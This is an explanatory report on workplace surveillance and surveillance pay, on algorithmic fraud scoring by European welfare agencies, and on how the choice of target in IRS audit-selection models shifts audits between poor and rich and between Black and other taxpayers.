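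Because the study was randomised, the effects on targets, repairs and hours can be read as causal. The dollar values also depend on a model of the contract, which accounts for income, effort and risk but leaves out the value of being trusted. If drivers value being trusted highly, they may have gained overall. But the extra trust solved a problem specific to this industry, where owners suspected drivers of wrecking their vehicles and honest drivers could not prove otherwise. An hourly paid warehouse picker has much less to gain from such proof.

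### Performance and stress

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of earlier studies, covering 73 samples and 17,512 people. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.19 with stress and 0.11 with performance on set tasks. Its correlation with a broader measure of performance was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Monitoring without a stated purpose had no detectable benefit for performance. The team's expanded 2022 version found no evidence that monitoring improves performance.

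Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, reached similar conclusions from 70 samples. Monitoring had a correlation of −0.01 with performance, 0.11 with stress and −0.10 with job satisfaction. Monitored workers were also slightly more likely to break rules or waste their employer's resources. The harm to well-being seemed greater when monitoring came with performance targets.

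These average effects are small, since a correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in stress. They also combine laboratory and field studies. Laboratory studies can assign monitoring at random, but their tasks can be unlike real jobs. One asked undergraduates to put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Field studies cover real jobs, but monitored and unmonitored workers may differ in other ways that distort the comparison. Siegel and colleagues think laboratory studies probably understate the effects. The link with stress is probably at least partly causal, since it appears in both meta-analyses and across different kinds of monitoring.

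Some employers may get better work from monitoring. *The Invisible Eye?*, which reports two field studies, found that call quality was higher when workers were assessed more often. This correlation doesn't show that frequent assessment improves calls, because managers who assess people more often may also train them better.

The lack of an average effect on performance is consistent with Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, in which monitoring lets the employer pay less for the same effort per worker. Neither meta-analysis reports effects on pay, so the model's central prediction remains largely untested.

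### Pace, injury and autonomy

The American survey by Equitable Growth suggests larger harms, but its results are correlations. Among workers whose productivity was monitored electronically "all the time", 46% said they worked faster than was healthy or safe, compared with 15% of those who were never monitored this way. The constantly monitored workers were also more likely to feel anxious at work (53% against 41%).

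About 9% of constantly monitored workers reported an injury at work in the previous year, compared with 4% of those without productivity monitoring. After adjusting for differences between workers and workplaces, the gap was slightly smaller, with rates of 9.6% and 5.2%. But only about 90 people in the sample reported an injury, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Part of it may also arise because employers monitor dangerous work more closely, in ways the adjustment missed.

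Among workers who strongly agreed that their employer used monitoring for discipline, 57% reported working at an unsafe pace, compared with 14% of those who strongly disagreed. There was no such link between unsafe pace and monitoring that workers thought was meant to protect their safety or improve their performance. Punishment may well make people rush, though people who already feel overworked may also be quicker to suspect their employer's motives.

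In Europe, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani linked physical monitoring to worse conditions, including less autonomy, more intense work, less flexible schedules and more unsocial hours. The links were strongest when employers combined certain practices. In a companion paper (2026), they linked algorithmic management to less autonomy, less ability to take breaks and more stress. Software that directs tasks or sets the pace was most strongly linked to lost discretion and more intense work.

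Both papers use the AIM-WORK survey, which cannot show whether the technology caused these conditions. Lorry drivers, for example, worked unsocial hours long before GPS. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), based on the same survey, found the negative links almost exclusively in Central and Eastern Europe; results in Western Europe were generally neutral. It attributes the contrast to labour market institutions, though differences in the jobs could also contribute. If the paper is right, the harm depends heavily on what employers are free to do with the software.

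### Pay set from surveillance data

Employers can also use monitoring to pay people different amounts for the same work. In Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages*, the law professor Veena Dubal and the political scientist Wilneida Negrón call this "surveillance pay". Some systems calculate individual wages, often in real time, from data on workers' behaviour and market conditions. Others set the pay bands and bonus rules for a whole workforce.

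A firm could profit by paying each worker the least they would accept. Suppose three drivers would accept a minimum of $10, $14 and $18 for the same trip. A firm that needs all three and pays a uniform rate must offer everyone $18, or $54 in total. If it can use software to work out each driver's minimum, it can pay $42 instead. The $12 it saves is what the first two drivers would have earned above their minimums.

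The evidence that firms use monitoring data to set individual workers' pay comes mainly from ride-hailing and is suggestive, not conclusive. Dubal and Negrón describe a Lyft driver, Nicole, who used to stop work each Saturday once she had made $200. Within two months her daily earnings had dropped by as much as $50, and over the following year they fell by another $50. Lyft may have learned how little she would accept, but more drivers competing for the same passengers could have had the same effect. In an experiment run by California drivers, Uber and Lyft offered different pay for identical work. This is better evidence of unequal pay, but it does not show which data produced the differences.

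To find out whether surveillance pay is spreading, Dubal and Negrón reviewed 500 companies that sell AI tools for managing workers. They judged 20 of them, or 4%, highly likely to enable it, in fields such as health care, customer service and logistics. Sixteen of the 20 connected their products directly to payroll or personnel systems, and most products did not show workers the data or logic behind their pay. The review covers what vendors sell and does not estimate how many people are paid this way.

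Errors in the data can cost workers money even when nobody intends to underpay them. In a case that Dubal and Negrón take from a 2022 White House document, delivery drivers lost bonuses because a company's AI cameras penalised them when other cars cut them off. Shapiro and Stiglitz described a related problem in 1984. If workers had to post a bond that they would forfeit when caught shirking, they noted, the employer could keep the money by making false accusations, which outsiders would struggle to check. An employer whose own cameras determine bonuses could withhold them in the same way.

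### Monitoring during union campaigns

Individualised pay can also make it harder for workers to bargain together. In one of Dubal's studies, Uber drivers who earned different amounts for similar work wondered what they were doing wrong or what others had figured out. People who blame themselves or envy their colleagues are less likely to demand a better rate for everyone.

Employers can also use monitoring to find out who is organising. This works much like the wage model, with organising in place of shirking. An organiser considers both the likelihood of being identified and the severity of the punishment, so better detection can deter people even if the punishment stays the same. American law forbids employers to punish most workers for organising, but that protection is much less reassuring to workers who doubt they could prove why they lost their shifts.

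American workers usually form a union by winning a vote overseen by the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency. Surveys of union organisers cited by Equitable Growth found that employers used electronic surveillance in 14% of these elections in 1999–2003 and 32% in 2016–2021. The increase is large, but workplace surveillance generally became cheaper and more common over the same period, and organisers may have become better at noticing it. The figures also exclude campaigns that collapsed before a vote, where surveillance may have been most effective, and do not show how often surveillance changed the result of an election.

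There is less evidence that employers use pay software against organisers. A union in Japan has alleged that its members' employer used such software to pay organisers less. Such claims are hard to prove or disprove without access to the software.

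## How welfare agencies score claimants for investigation

Several European welfare agencies use software to decide which claimants to investigate, and an investigation can delay or stop the payment a household lives on. Journalists and auditors who have tested some of these systems found that they improved accuracy modestly at best, and that some blameless claimants were much more likely than others to come under suspicion. In the best-known disasters, in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, governments went beyond choosing whom to check and used automated calculations or rigid rules to declare that people owed money.

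### From an old file to a stopped payment

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a fraud model that the consultancy Accenture had helped build on its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. Outsiders have an unusually full view of the model because Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, spent nearly two years obtaining the source code, the trained model and the data behind it. The city released some of this material by accident.

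The process began with the files of people the city had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud". The "fraud" label covered both cheating and honest mistakes. Each file contained 315 variables, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' impressions of the person, some of which were about physical appearance.

The software built 500 decision trees from these files. A tree is a series of questions, such as whether the person is a woman, that ends in a number. Each new tree corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones, and the combined numbers give a risk score between 0 and 1. Rotterdam ranked its recipients by score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. Some had to send in bank statements, and others received home visits, where investigators reportedly searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes. A small error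 could lead to a benefit cut, a large repayment demand or the loss of all benefits.

To see what drove the scores, Lighthouse Reports copied the data and changed one characteristic at a time. People were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged when their Dutch was set to poor as when it was set to good. Women were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as men. An invented migrant mother with money problems was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man with the opposite characteristics. The newsroom did not have the investigations' results, so it could not compare these differences with how often each group had broken the rules.

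The city's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. One AI ethicist who reviewed its performance called it "essentially random guessing", which seems too harsh if the city's figure is right. Random checks found that 21% of recipients had broken some rule. A 50% improvement would raise that rate to about 32% among the people the model selects, so roughly two-thirds of those investigated would still have broken no rules.

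### How old suspicions get into the score

About half the people in Rotterdam's training files had broken a rule, compared with 21% in the random sample. The files were unrepresentative because the city had chosen some people through random checks, some through anonymous tips and some through themed investigations, which could target, for example, all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

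Suppose 20% of both men and women have an error in their claims. Investigators check 1,000 men at random and find 200 errors. They also check 1,000 women after tip-offs and find 400. A model trained on these files will rate women as twice as risky as men, although both groups make errors equally often. Deleting gender from the data may not help, because the model can pick up the same pattern from variables that differ between men and women, such as part-time work.

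This distortion arises when investigators choose people from different groups by different methods, or judge them by different standards. Checking one group more often does not cause it by itself. If investigators had picked people at random within each group, the model's training data would have shown an error rate of about 20% in both, however many people they checked. Once the distortion exists, retraining can reinforce it. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, so a group with low scores would get few checks that could show the scores were wrong.

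Training data drawn from past investigations can also underrepresent some groups. A representative training set would have contained about 880 people under 27, but Rotterdam's had 52. Age was still the most important variable in the model, and being young raised a person's score. Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2* reports that the city's auditors criticised the reliance on people who had already been reinvestigated. According to Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *Gekleurde technologie* (2021), the city accepted all the auditors' recommendations. The city later told councillors that it had last used the model in 2021 and had paused work on a successor.

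### France's random training sample

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, trains its scoring model on people chosen at random. The agency pays 13.8 million households a month and checks a random sample of 6,000 files each year. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains how it used two of these samples to build the score it introduced in January 2026. The model is a logistic regression, which gives each variable a fixed weight. CNAF will leave it unchanged for several years so that the files it selects do not influence the model.

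The score estimates the chance that a household has been overpaid by at least €600 over six months or longer. In the random samples, 18% of files had such an overpayment. CNAF excluded nationality, gender, address, and records of past checks and of people's contact with the agency. One version of the model, for periods before the agency began pre-filling income declarations, has 17 variables. Other things being equal, the risk is higher for households that receive the minimum income benefit or an in-work benefit, and lower for those earning more than 1.5 times the minimum wage.

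Training a model on a random sample of claimants removes the bias from past choices about whom to investigate, but poor households will still tend to get higher scores. They depend more on benefits whose amount changes with income, so they have more chances to make a costly mistake. A model that predicts overpayments well will therefore flag them more often.

Fifteen organisations challenged CNAF's scoring in the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024, and ten more joined in January 2026. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) argues for the coalition that the system deliberately targets the most disadvantaged. The national ombudsperson also told the court that the algorithm was discriminatory. The coalition's strongest evidence may be an internal CNAF study from 2025 that it says acknowledged discriminatory effects. According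 to a court brief by La Quadrature du Net (2026), the study covered both the old and new models.

The campaigners list disability benefits among the factors that raise a score. These benefits cannot directly raise a score in the new model, because CNAF tested variables for them and the final version includes none. The old model was still in use when the case began.

Score-based checks made up less than 1% of CNAF's checks in 2024 but 46% of those carried out in person, the most intrusive kind. Officials classified the case as fraud in 7% of score-based checks. Overpayments must have turned up in a larger share, since most errors are not deliberate. CNAF expects pre-filled declarations to make many other checks unnecessary and plans to move some of the freed staff to score-based checks.

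Police have also used the checks for their own purposes by asking benefit offices to check people, as La Quadrature du Net (2026) revealed in 2025. In November 2026, the group announced a lawsuit against the protocols that allow these exchanges.

### Sweden's secret model

Försäkringskassan, Sweden's social insurance agency, used machine learning to score parents who claimed benefits while caring for a sick child and to choose which of them to check. It automatically sent the highest-scoring cases to investigators who handle suspected deliberate fraud. According to Lighthouse Reports (2024), people under investigation did not know that an algorithm had flagged them. The agency refused to tell journalists even how many people the system had flagged, arguing that the details would help fraudsters.

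The journalists instead got the data from ISF, an independent body that supervises the agency. In 2018 ISF had concluded that the model did not treat claimants equally, but the agency rejected that conclusion. The data covered 6,129 people investigated in 2017, of whom the model had selected 5,082 and the agency had picked 1,047 at random. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet used the random cases to estimate how often each group of claimants made mistakes, then compared this with the model's choices.

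| Groups compared | Ratio of chances of being selected | Ratio of false positive rates | Ratio of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women to men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign to Swedish background | nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree to degree | 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below to above median income | 3.0 | over 3 | 1.09 |

The result for women is the hardest to defend. In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected them more often, and its selections of women were correct less often. *Excess use of Temporary Parental Benefit* (2007), which reports an older experiment on the same benefit, estimated that 28% of men's use was unjustified, compared with 19% of women's.

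The agency had a partial defence for the other three groups, people with foreign backgrounds, low incomes or no degree, because flags were more often correct for them. But the model selected these groups more heavily than their share of mistakes in the random sample would justify. Any one parent was unlikely to be selected, since the model picked about one in 190 of the 978,000 applicants. The data are from 2017, and the agency refused to release newer figures.

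Försäkringskassan had a fairness test, but a model could pass it while selecting nearly four times as many women as men. A group failed the first step only if its share of the people flagged was double or half its share of the random sample, or differed from it by more than 30 percentage points. Only groups that failed went on to the second step, which checked whether the model's flags were correct. When the journalists applied the test to the 2017 data, the model passed.

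The agency did not dispute the journalists' analysis. It replied that its models were more accurate than random selection, and that being wrongly selected was no disadvantage because a human investigator makes the final decision. But the investigation itself can delay payments to parents.

The fraud estimates used to justify the system were also weak. The agency put deliberate cheating in this benefit at SEK 800 million a year, but it had counted every application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud without establishing intent. Under that rule, nearly a quarter of incorrect applications counted as fraud, compared with just over 6% under a four-day limit. Prosecutors reported outcomes in 1,054 cases in 2023, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. These figures give little support to the agency's estimate, although intent is hard to prove and some of the remaining cases may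 have been deliberate.

Amnesty International (2024), which had reviewed the journalists' methods, called for an immediate end to the system. In June 2025 the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection with a letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, that cited the Lighthouse article. The welfare agency replied in September that it had stopped using the model about a month earlier. IMY closed the case in November without ruling on whether the model had been legal (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025).

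The agency said it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's new AI law, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*. It had no plans to bring the model back, because employers now sent it absence data directly and it expected these data to be fairly accurate.

### Denmark's many models

Udbetaling Danmark, the authority that pays many of Denmark's benefits, uses a set of narrower models. One, called "Really Single", is meant to identify people who claim as single but may have a partner. According to the Pulitzer Center, the head of the fraud unit increased the number of state databases the unit could search from three to nine. These cover people's taxes, homes, cars, relationships, employers, travel and citizenship.

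Amnesty studied the Danish system between May 2022 and April 2024, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. It concluded that the tools amounted to mass surveillance and risked discrimination against disabled people, migrants, refugees and racialised groups. The Danish authorities supplied redacted documents but refused a joint audit of the code and data. They also rejected Amnesty's view that the system probably counted as social scoring, which EU law bans. Amnesty's findings therefore concern the design of the models and the risks it creates. Without the results of actual checks, nobody outside the agency can calculate error rates like those calculated from ISF's data in Sweden.

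### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried harder than any of these agencies to avoid discrimination. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to screen new welfare applications. A caseworker normally reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, but more than half of those investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the city's figures. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) reports that officials hoped to investigate fewer people with the model, find a larger share of errors and save €2.4 million a year.

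Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 and chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets people see how each variable affects the score. The model used 15 variables, such as a person's assets and past benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city trained it on data from 3,400 earlier investigations. An application with a score above 0.56 would go to an investigator.

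The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected and persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022 the council called for the whole experiment to end, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate.

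Officials then had to choose a definition of fairness. They wanted to spread needless investigations evenly, so they chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports published results for the original model, which show that much depended on this choice.

| Original Smart Check model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
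| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

By the first three measures the model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants. By the fourth, its flags were less reliable for Dutch ones.

The city first tested the model on about a year of past applications. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged Dutch people and women.

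To correct the model, the city changed how much each old case counted in training. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western files and 45 of 100 Western files contain a problem. If each problem file counts as 0.875 of a case in the first group and 1.167 cases in the second, and the clean files are adjusted in the opposite direction, both groups have a problem rate of 52.5%. The model is then much less likely to learn to treat variables associated with nationality as signs of risk.

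On the old applications, the method made Western and non-Western applicants almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false positive rates between parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing nationalities overall could leave a smaller group, such as migrant women, worse off.

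In 2023 Amsterdam ran the model on nearly 1,600 live welfare applications. The city says an enforcement officer checked the cases after the model labelled them. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications with real problems. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged more often than non-Dutch ones.

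The model flagged too many applicants because its cut-off suited the training cases, more than half of which contained a problem. Caseworkers flagged only about 7% of ordinary applicants, so the cut-off was too low for new cases. The city could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Even an unbiased model would show a gap of 22% or more between men and women about one time in five in a pilot of this size, if one in ten applicants was wrongly flagged and half were women.

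The project's managers wanted another year of testing, but they could not confidently rule out that the model discriminated. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm that had shown enormous bias. The city had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on Deloitte. It went back to having caseworkers decide whom to investigate, though it had just measured bias in their decisions too. It promised a report on that bias but postponed it several times.

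The pilot is good evidence that a model can pass a fairness test on old cases and still produce unfair results on new ones. It is weaker evidence against models in general, since the cut-off was wrong and the sample was small. Accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. If the model replaced them, as Lighthouse reports in its technical analysis, the city could compare it only with the caseworkers' earlier record.

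### When governments automated the debt

When an agency uses a risk score, an investigator can still find that nothing is wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, skipped the investigation and calculated a debt. It divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly claimed benefits for the other half appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. The government then asked them to prove otherwise or repay.

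In 2019 the government conceded in court that such averages could not establish a debt. The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in a settlement that included legal costs. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

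Michigan used its MiDAS system to make fraud findings as well as to flag claims. Between 2013 and 2015 the system compared unemployment claims with other records and treated many discrepancies as fraud, which carried a penalty of four times the amount overpaid. The state falsely accused about 40,000 people. It later reviewed some 22,000 fraud findings that the system had made without human involvement and overturned 93% of them. In 2022 the state agreed to a US$20 million settlement.

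In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. A risk model helped select parents for investigation, but it is unclear how much it contributed to the scandal. Much of the damage came from officials who demanded repayment of a whole year's benefit over minor errors. The state later promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, which would come to more than €1 billion for 35,000 people.

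These three cases illustrate what happens when a government treats a mismatch or a small error as proof and leaves the claimant to disprove it, but they are poor evidence of how accurate risk scores are. Even an unbiased selection model would not have protected Dutch parents from the repayment rules.

### Model, caseworker or chance

Agencies have a duty to pay people correctly, and fraud and error can involve large sums. CNAF reports that it detected €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million the year before. The score accounted for only 26% of the fraud cases detected in 2024. The scale of the problem varies greatly between benefits. One estimate put fraud at 0.39% of all benefits paid in France, while the Swedish experiment of 2006 attributed 22.5% of the cost of the sick-child benefit to unjustified use.

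The agencies' best argument is that random checks would burden more honest people. At Rotterdam's rates, 1,000 model-based checks would find about 315 people who had broken a rule and 685 who had done nothing wrong. To find 315 rule-breakers by random selection, the city would have to investigate about 1,500 people, including 1,185 who had done nothing wrong. But the model's 685 would be disproportionately young, poor or weak in Dutch, and the same people could be selected year after year, whereas random selection would spread its larger burden evenly.

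Abandoning a model does not remove prejudice either. Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased, and *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), a report by Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen, found signs of ethnic discrimination in several agencies' decisions on support and checks. A model's bias is at least easier to measure and correct, if the agency keeps the necessary data and lets somebody examine it.

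Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that no correction can make risk profiling acceptable, and calls for a ban on it in social security, policing and migration. Its central objection is that profiling targets people because they resemble past offenders, whatever they have done themselves. It also argues that data about people always reflect past injustice, and that governments have published very little evidence that profiling works. It is right about the lack of published evidence for most of the systems described here. The objection to targeting people by resemblance also applies to a caseworker's hunches, so it favours random checks, or checks prompted by a specific discrepancy in a claim, over both models and intuition. CNAF's own ethics committee seems to expect this argument to spread. According to the minutes of its November 2025 meeting, which CNAF published,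 a debate about random checks will be difficult to avoid.

A fair test would randomly divide claimants into three groups. A model would choose whom to check in the first, caseworkers in the second and a lottery in the third, with the same number of checks in each. Investigators would follow a fixed procedure without knowing how each case was chosen, since they might search harder if they knew software had flagged it. For each group, the agency would then record the money recovered, the underpayments corrected, the number of blameless people investigated and the days those people waited for their benefits.

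About 300 checks per method would usually be enough to distinguish a success rate of 30% from one of 20%. Testing for discrimination takes many more people. An agency would need about 3,800 women and 3,800 men, several times as many as Amsterdam had in its pilot, to reliably detect that a method wrongly flags 12% of women but 10% of men.

The trial should also include a fourth option, preventing the errors. France now fills in claimants' income declarations with data from employers and benefit bodies, and Sweden receives absence records from employers. Mistakes prevented this way don't have to be found later using a model, caseworker or lottery, although an error in an employer's records could then affect a claimant who had reported everything correctly.

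## How the choice of target decides whether claimants or taxpayers are checked

Every scoring model predicts a target that its designers choose. European welfare agencies chose errors in benefit claims, so their models could only flag claimants for investigation. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has a wider choice because it collects taxes and also pays benefits to low earners through the tax system. Research on its audits suggests that changing the target can shift them from poor families to business owners, and from Black taxpayers to others, even though the software isn't given anyone's race.

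### Audit rates by race

The IRS does not record race, so *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. It used 148 million tax returns for 2014, about 780,000 of which the IRS had audited.

The calculation starts from the Black share of the population, about 12%, which gives odds of 12 to 88. Suppose someone's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, their surname is three times as common, and Black people are twice as likely as others to live in their neighbourhood. Multiplying the odds by 2 × 3 × 2 gives 144 to 88, or a 62% probability that the person is Black. This assumes the three clues are independent among people of the same race, which is not quite true, so the researchers tested their method on about 2.5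 million taxpayers they could match to North Carolina voter records, where people had stated their own race.

They then compared audit rates in two ways. The first method counts the person in the example as 62% Black and 38% non-Black, which blurs the two groups and understates the gap. It gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a ratio of 2.9. The second fits a straight line relating the audit rate to the probability of being Black, and compares its two ends. This overstates the gap, because people with distinctively Black names and neighbourhoods also tend to have other characteristics that attract audits, such as low incomes. It gave a ratio of 4.7. The North Carolina records supported treating the two results as lower and upper limits.

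Most of the racial gap in audit rates arose among claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers worth up to $6,143 in 2014 for a family with three or more children. The IRS audited about 1.45% of claimants and 0.31% of everyone else. Black taxpayers claim the credit more often, but in the study's main breakdown this explained only about a fifth of the gap. Over two-thirds came from differences among claimants, since the IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. Other breakdowns put the share from differences among claimants between 32% and 83%.

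These audits can be hard on families. About two-thirds take place before the IRS pays the refund, so the family has to wait for money it may need for rent. The IRS conducts 94% of the audits by mail and generally refuses the claim if it gets no reply.

### Two targets for the same claimants

The IRS keeps its selection models secret, but public documents describe its main programme for auditing EITC claimants as a search for people who claim credits they are not entitled to. To see how much the choice of target mattered, Elzayn and colleagues built their own models and tested them on returns that the IRS had audited at random. One model predicted overclaimed credits, and another predicted all unpaid tax, including tax on undeclared income. Each selected the same share of claimants as the IRS had.

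| How claimants are selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |

Targeting overclaimed credits finds different kinds of misreporting than targeting unpaid tax. Overclaimed credits often involve children, because claimants must meet detailed rules about how they are related to the child and where the child lives. Random audits found errors of this kind on 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants'. One likely reason is that Black parents are less often married, and people generally cannot claim an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child. The largest amounts of unpaid tax come from business owners who hide so much income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and few of these owners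 are Black.

The broader target was no more likely to select honest people. About 90% of the returns it selected had underpaid tax, compared with 89% under the credit target, and the average underpayment was $10,164 instead of $5,952. It also reversed the gap in audit rates, making other claimants nearly four times as likely as Black claimants to be audited. Whether people find that acceptable depends on whether they think audits should target the largest underpayments or fall on both groups at equal rates.

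The choice of target doesn't explain the whole gap in audit rates. Even a model that perfectly identified who had overclaimed credits would select 2.31% of Black claimants and 1.23% of others for audit, a gap just over half the size of the actual one. Some of the remainder probably comes from prediction errors. For example, the IRS uses birth records to check whether a child belongs to the person claiming, and the father's name is missing much more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

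Heavy auditing of EITC claimants began with a 1997 deal in which House Republicans agreed to preserve funding for the credit in exchange for tougher enforcement by the Clinton administration. According to Elzayn and colleagues, Congress does not require the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other unpaid tax. But in recent years at least 40% of individual audits have involved EITC returns. About a quarter of the credit's $64 billion annual cost, or roughly $16 billion, goes on improper payments. The IRS projects that taxpayers failed to pay $696 billion on time for 2022, according to an inspector general's review cited in Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026). That total includes tax owed by companies, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but improper EITC payments are clearly a small part of the problem.

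### Why a small budget favours small cases

Claimants are cheap to audit, which gives the IRS a practical reason to prefer them. For example, a hypothetical agency could audit simple credit claims by post or send trained examiners to check business returns.

| | Credit claims | Business returns |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 80% | 40% |
| Average unpaid tax if there is an error | $1,500 | $20,000 |
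| Expected unpaid tax per audit | $1,200 | $8,000 |
| Cost of an audit | $25 | $400 |
| Expected unpaid tax per dollar spent | $48 | $20 |

If the agency ranks returns by the probability of any error, the credit claims come first. With $40,000 it can audit 1,600 of them, and it will find $1.92 million. If it ranks returns by expected unpaid tax, the business returns come first, but with the same budget it can audit only 100 and will find $800,000. With this budget, the agency therefore does better to audit credit claims, even if its only aim is to raise money.

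The business returns are still worth auditing. Suppose there are 500 business returns and only 1,600 credit claims to check. Auditing all the business returns would cost another $200,000 and find $4 million, but the agency with the small budget would audit none of them.

Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, found much the same with real tax returns. They trained models on random audits from 2010 to 2014 and used each one to select 0.644% of taxpayers. A model that ranked people by their probability of having underpaid by more than $200 was right for about 96% of the people it selected, but it found only about $3 billion a year in unpaid tax and selected nobody from the best-paid fifth of taxpayers. When the researchers trained the same type of model to predict the amount of unpaid tax, its selections shifted to high earners and it found about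 $10 billion, but 23% of the people it selected had not underpaid.

A much simpler model, similar to the kind the IRS had long used, found $6 billion when it ranked people by probability. The more advanced model was better at its assigned task but raised half as much money. All these models used people's reported income as an input, but nobody had designed them to favour rich or poor people.

The results changed when Black and colleagues capped the cost of the audits at $125 million instead of capping their number. The selection that found the most money was then almost entirely low earners, whichever prediction model they used. Audits in the top tenth of incomes cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones. Among EITC claimants, Elzayn and colleagues estimated that an audit cost $370 on average if the return had substantial business income and $23 if it didn't.

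Postal audits are cheap partly because the IRS counts claimants who don't reply as non-compliant. In one study of postal EITC audits cited by Black and colleagues, up to 75% of the audits found non-compliance because the claimant had not replied, had never received the letter or had sent too little evidence. Some of these claimants may have been entitled to the money, so some of the apparent return on these audits may come from people who couldn't deal with the paperwork. Failure to reply is also more common among Black taxpayers.

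### The return on auditing high earners

For in-person audits, however, *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) estimated that an extra dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth of incomes brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people with below-median incomes. Trostle (2023), in *Costs and benefits of tax audits*, notes that the study concerns in-person audits, which probably explains why it seems to contradict the results for a fixed budget. When the tax agency can't send a cheap letter instead, the amount of tax at stake matters more.

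Much of the $12 is money that people pay in later years, after an audit has made them more careful. Using randomly selected audits, Boning and colleagues found that this later revenue was at least three times what the audit itself raised. The initial return averaged $2.17 per dollar spent across all the audits they studied. For the top 0.1% of earners it was more than $6, according to NBER's *Comparative Returns on IRS Audits by Income Groups*. The estimates of this later revenue are precise for the top tenth of earners as a whole but not for the top 1%, so the full return on auditing the very richest is less certain.

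The return could also shrink if the IRS audited many more high earners, since it would presumably start with the most promising cases. But the IRS cut audits by 40% between tax years 2010 and 2014, and Boning and colleagues found that the audits it dropped would have returned more per dollar than the average audit.

### What the IRS changed

The IRS (2023) told the Senate in a September 2023 letter that its own work had confirmed the general findings on race. It had begun to change how it selected EITC cases and planned to concentrate on high-end tax evasion. Accounting Today's *IRS to reduce audits of EITC claimants* reported that Commissioner Daniel Werfel had promised to "substantially" reduce the number of audits by mail focused on the EITC and some other credits in the 2024 fiscal year.

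Audits did shift towards higher incomes. The IRS began about 58,000 audits of people with incomes above $400,000 in fiscal 2024, up from 35,000 the year before, while it began fewer audits of everyone else. It had extra money from the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 and had hired thousands of staff. Finding out whether the racial gap also narrowed would require repeating the study on newer returns.

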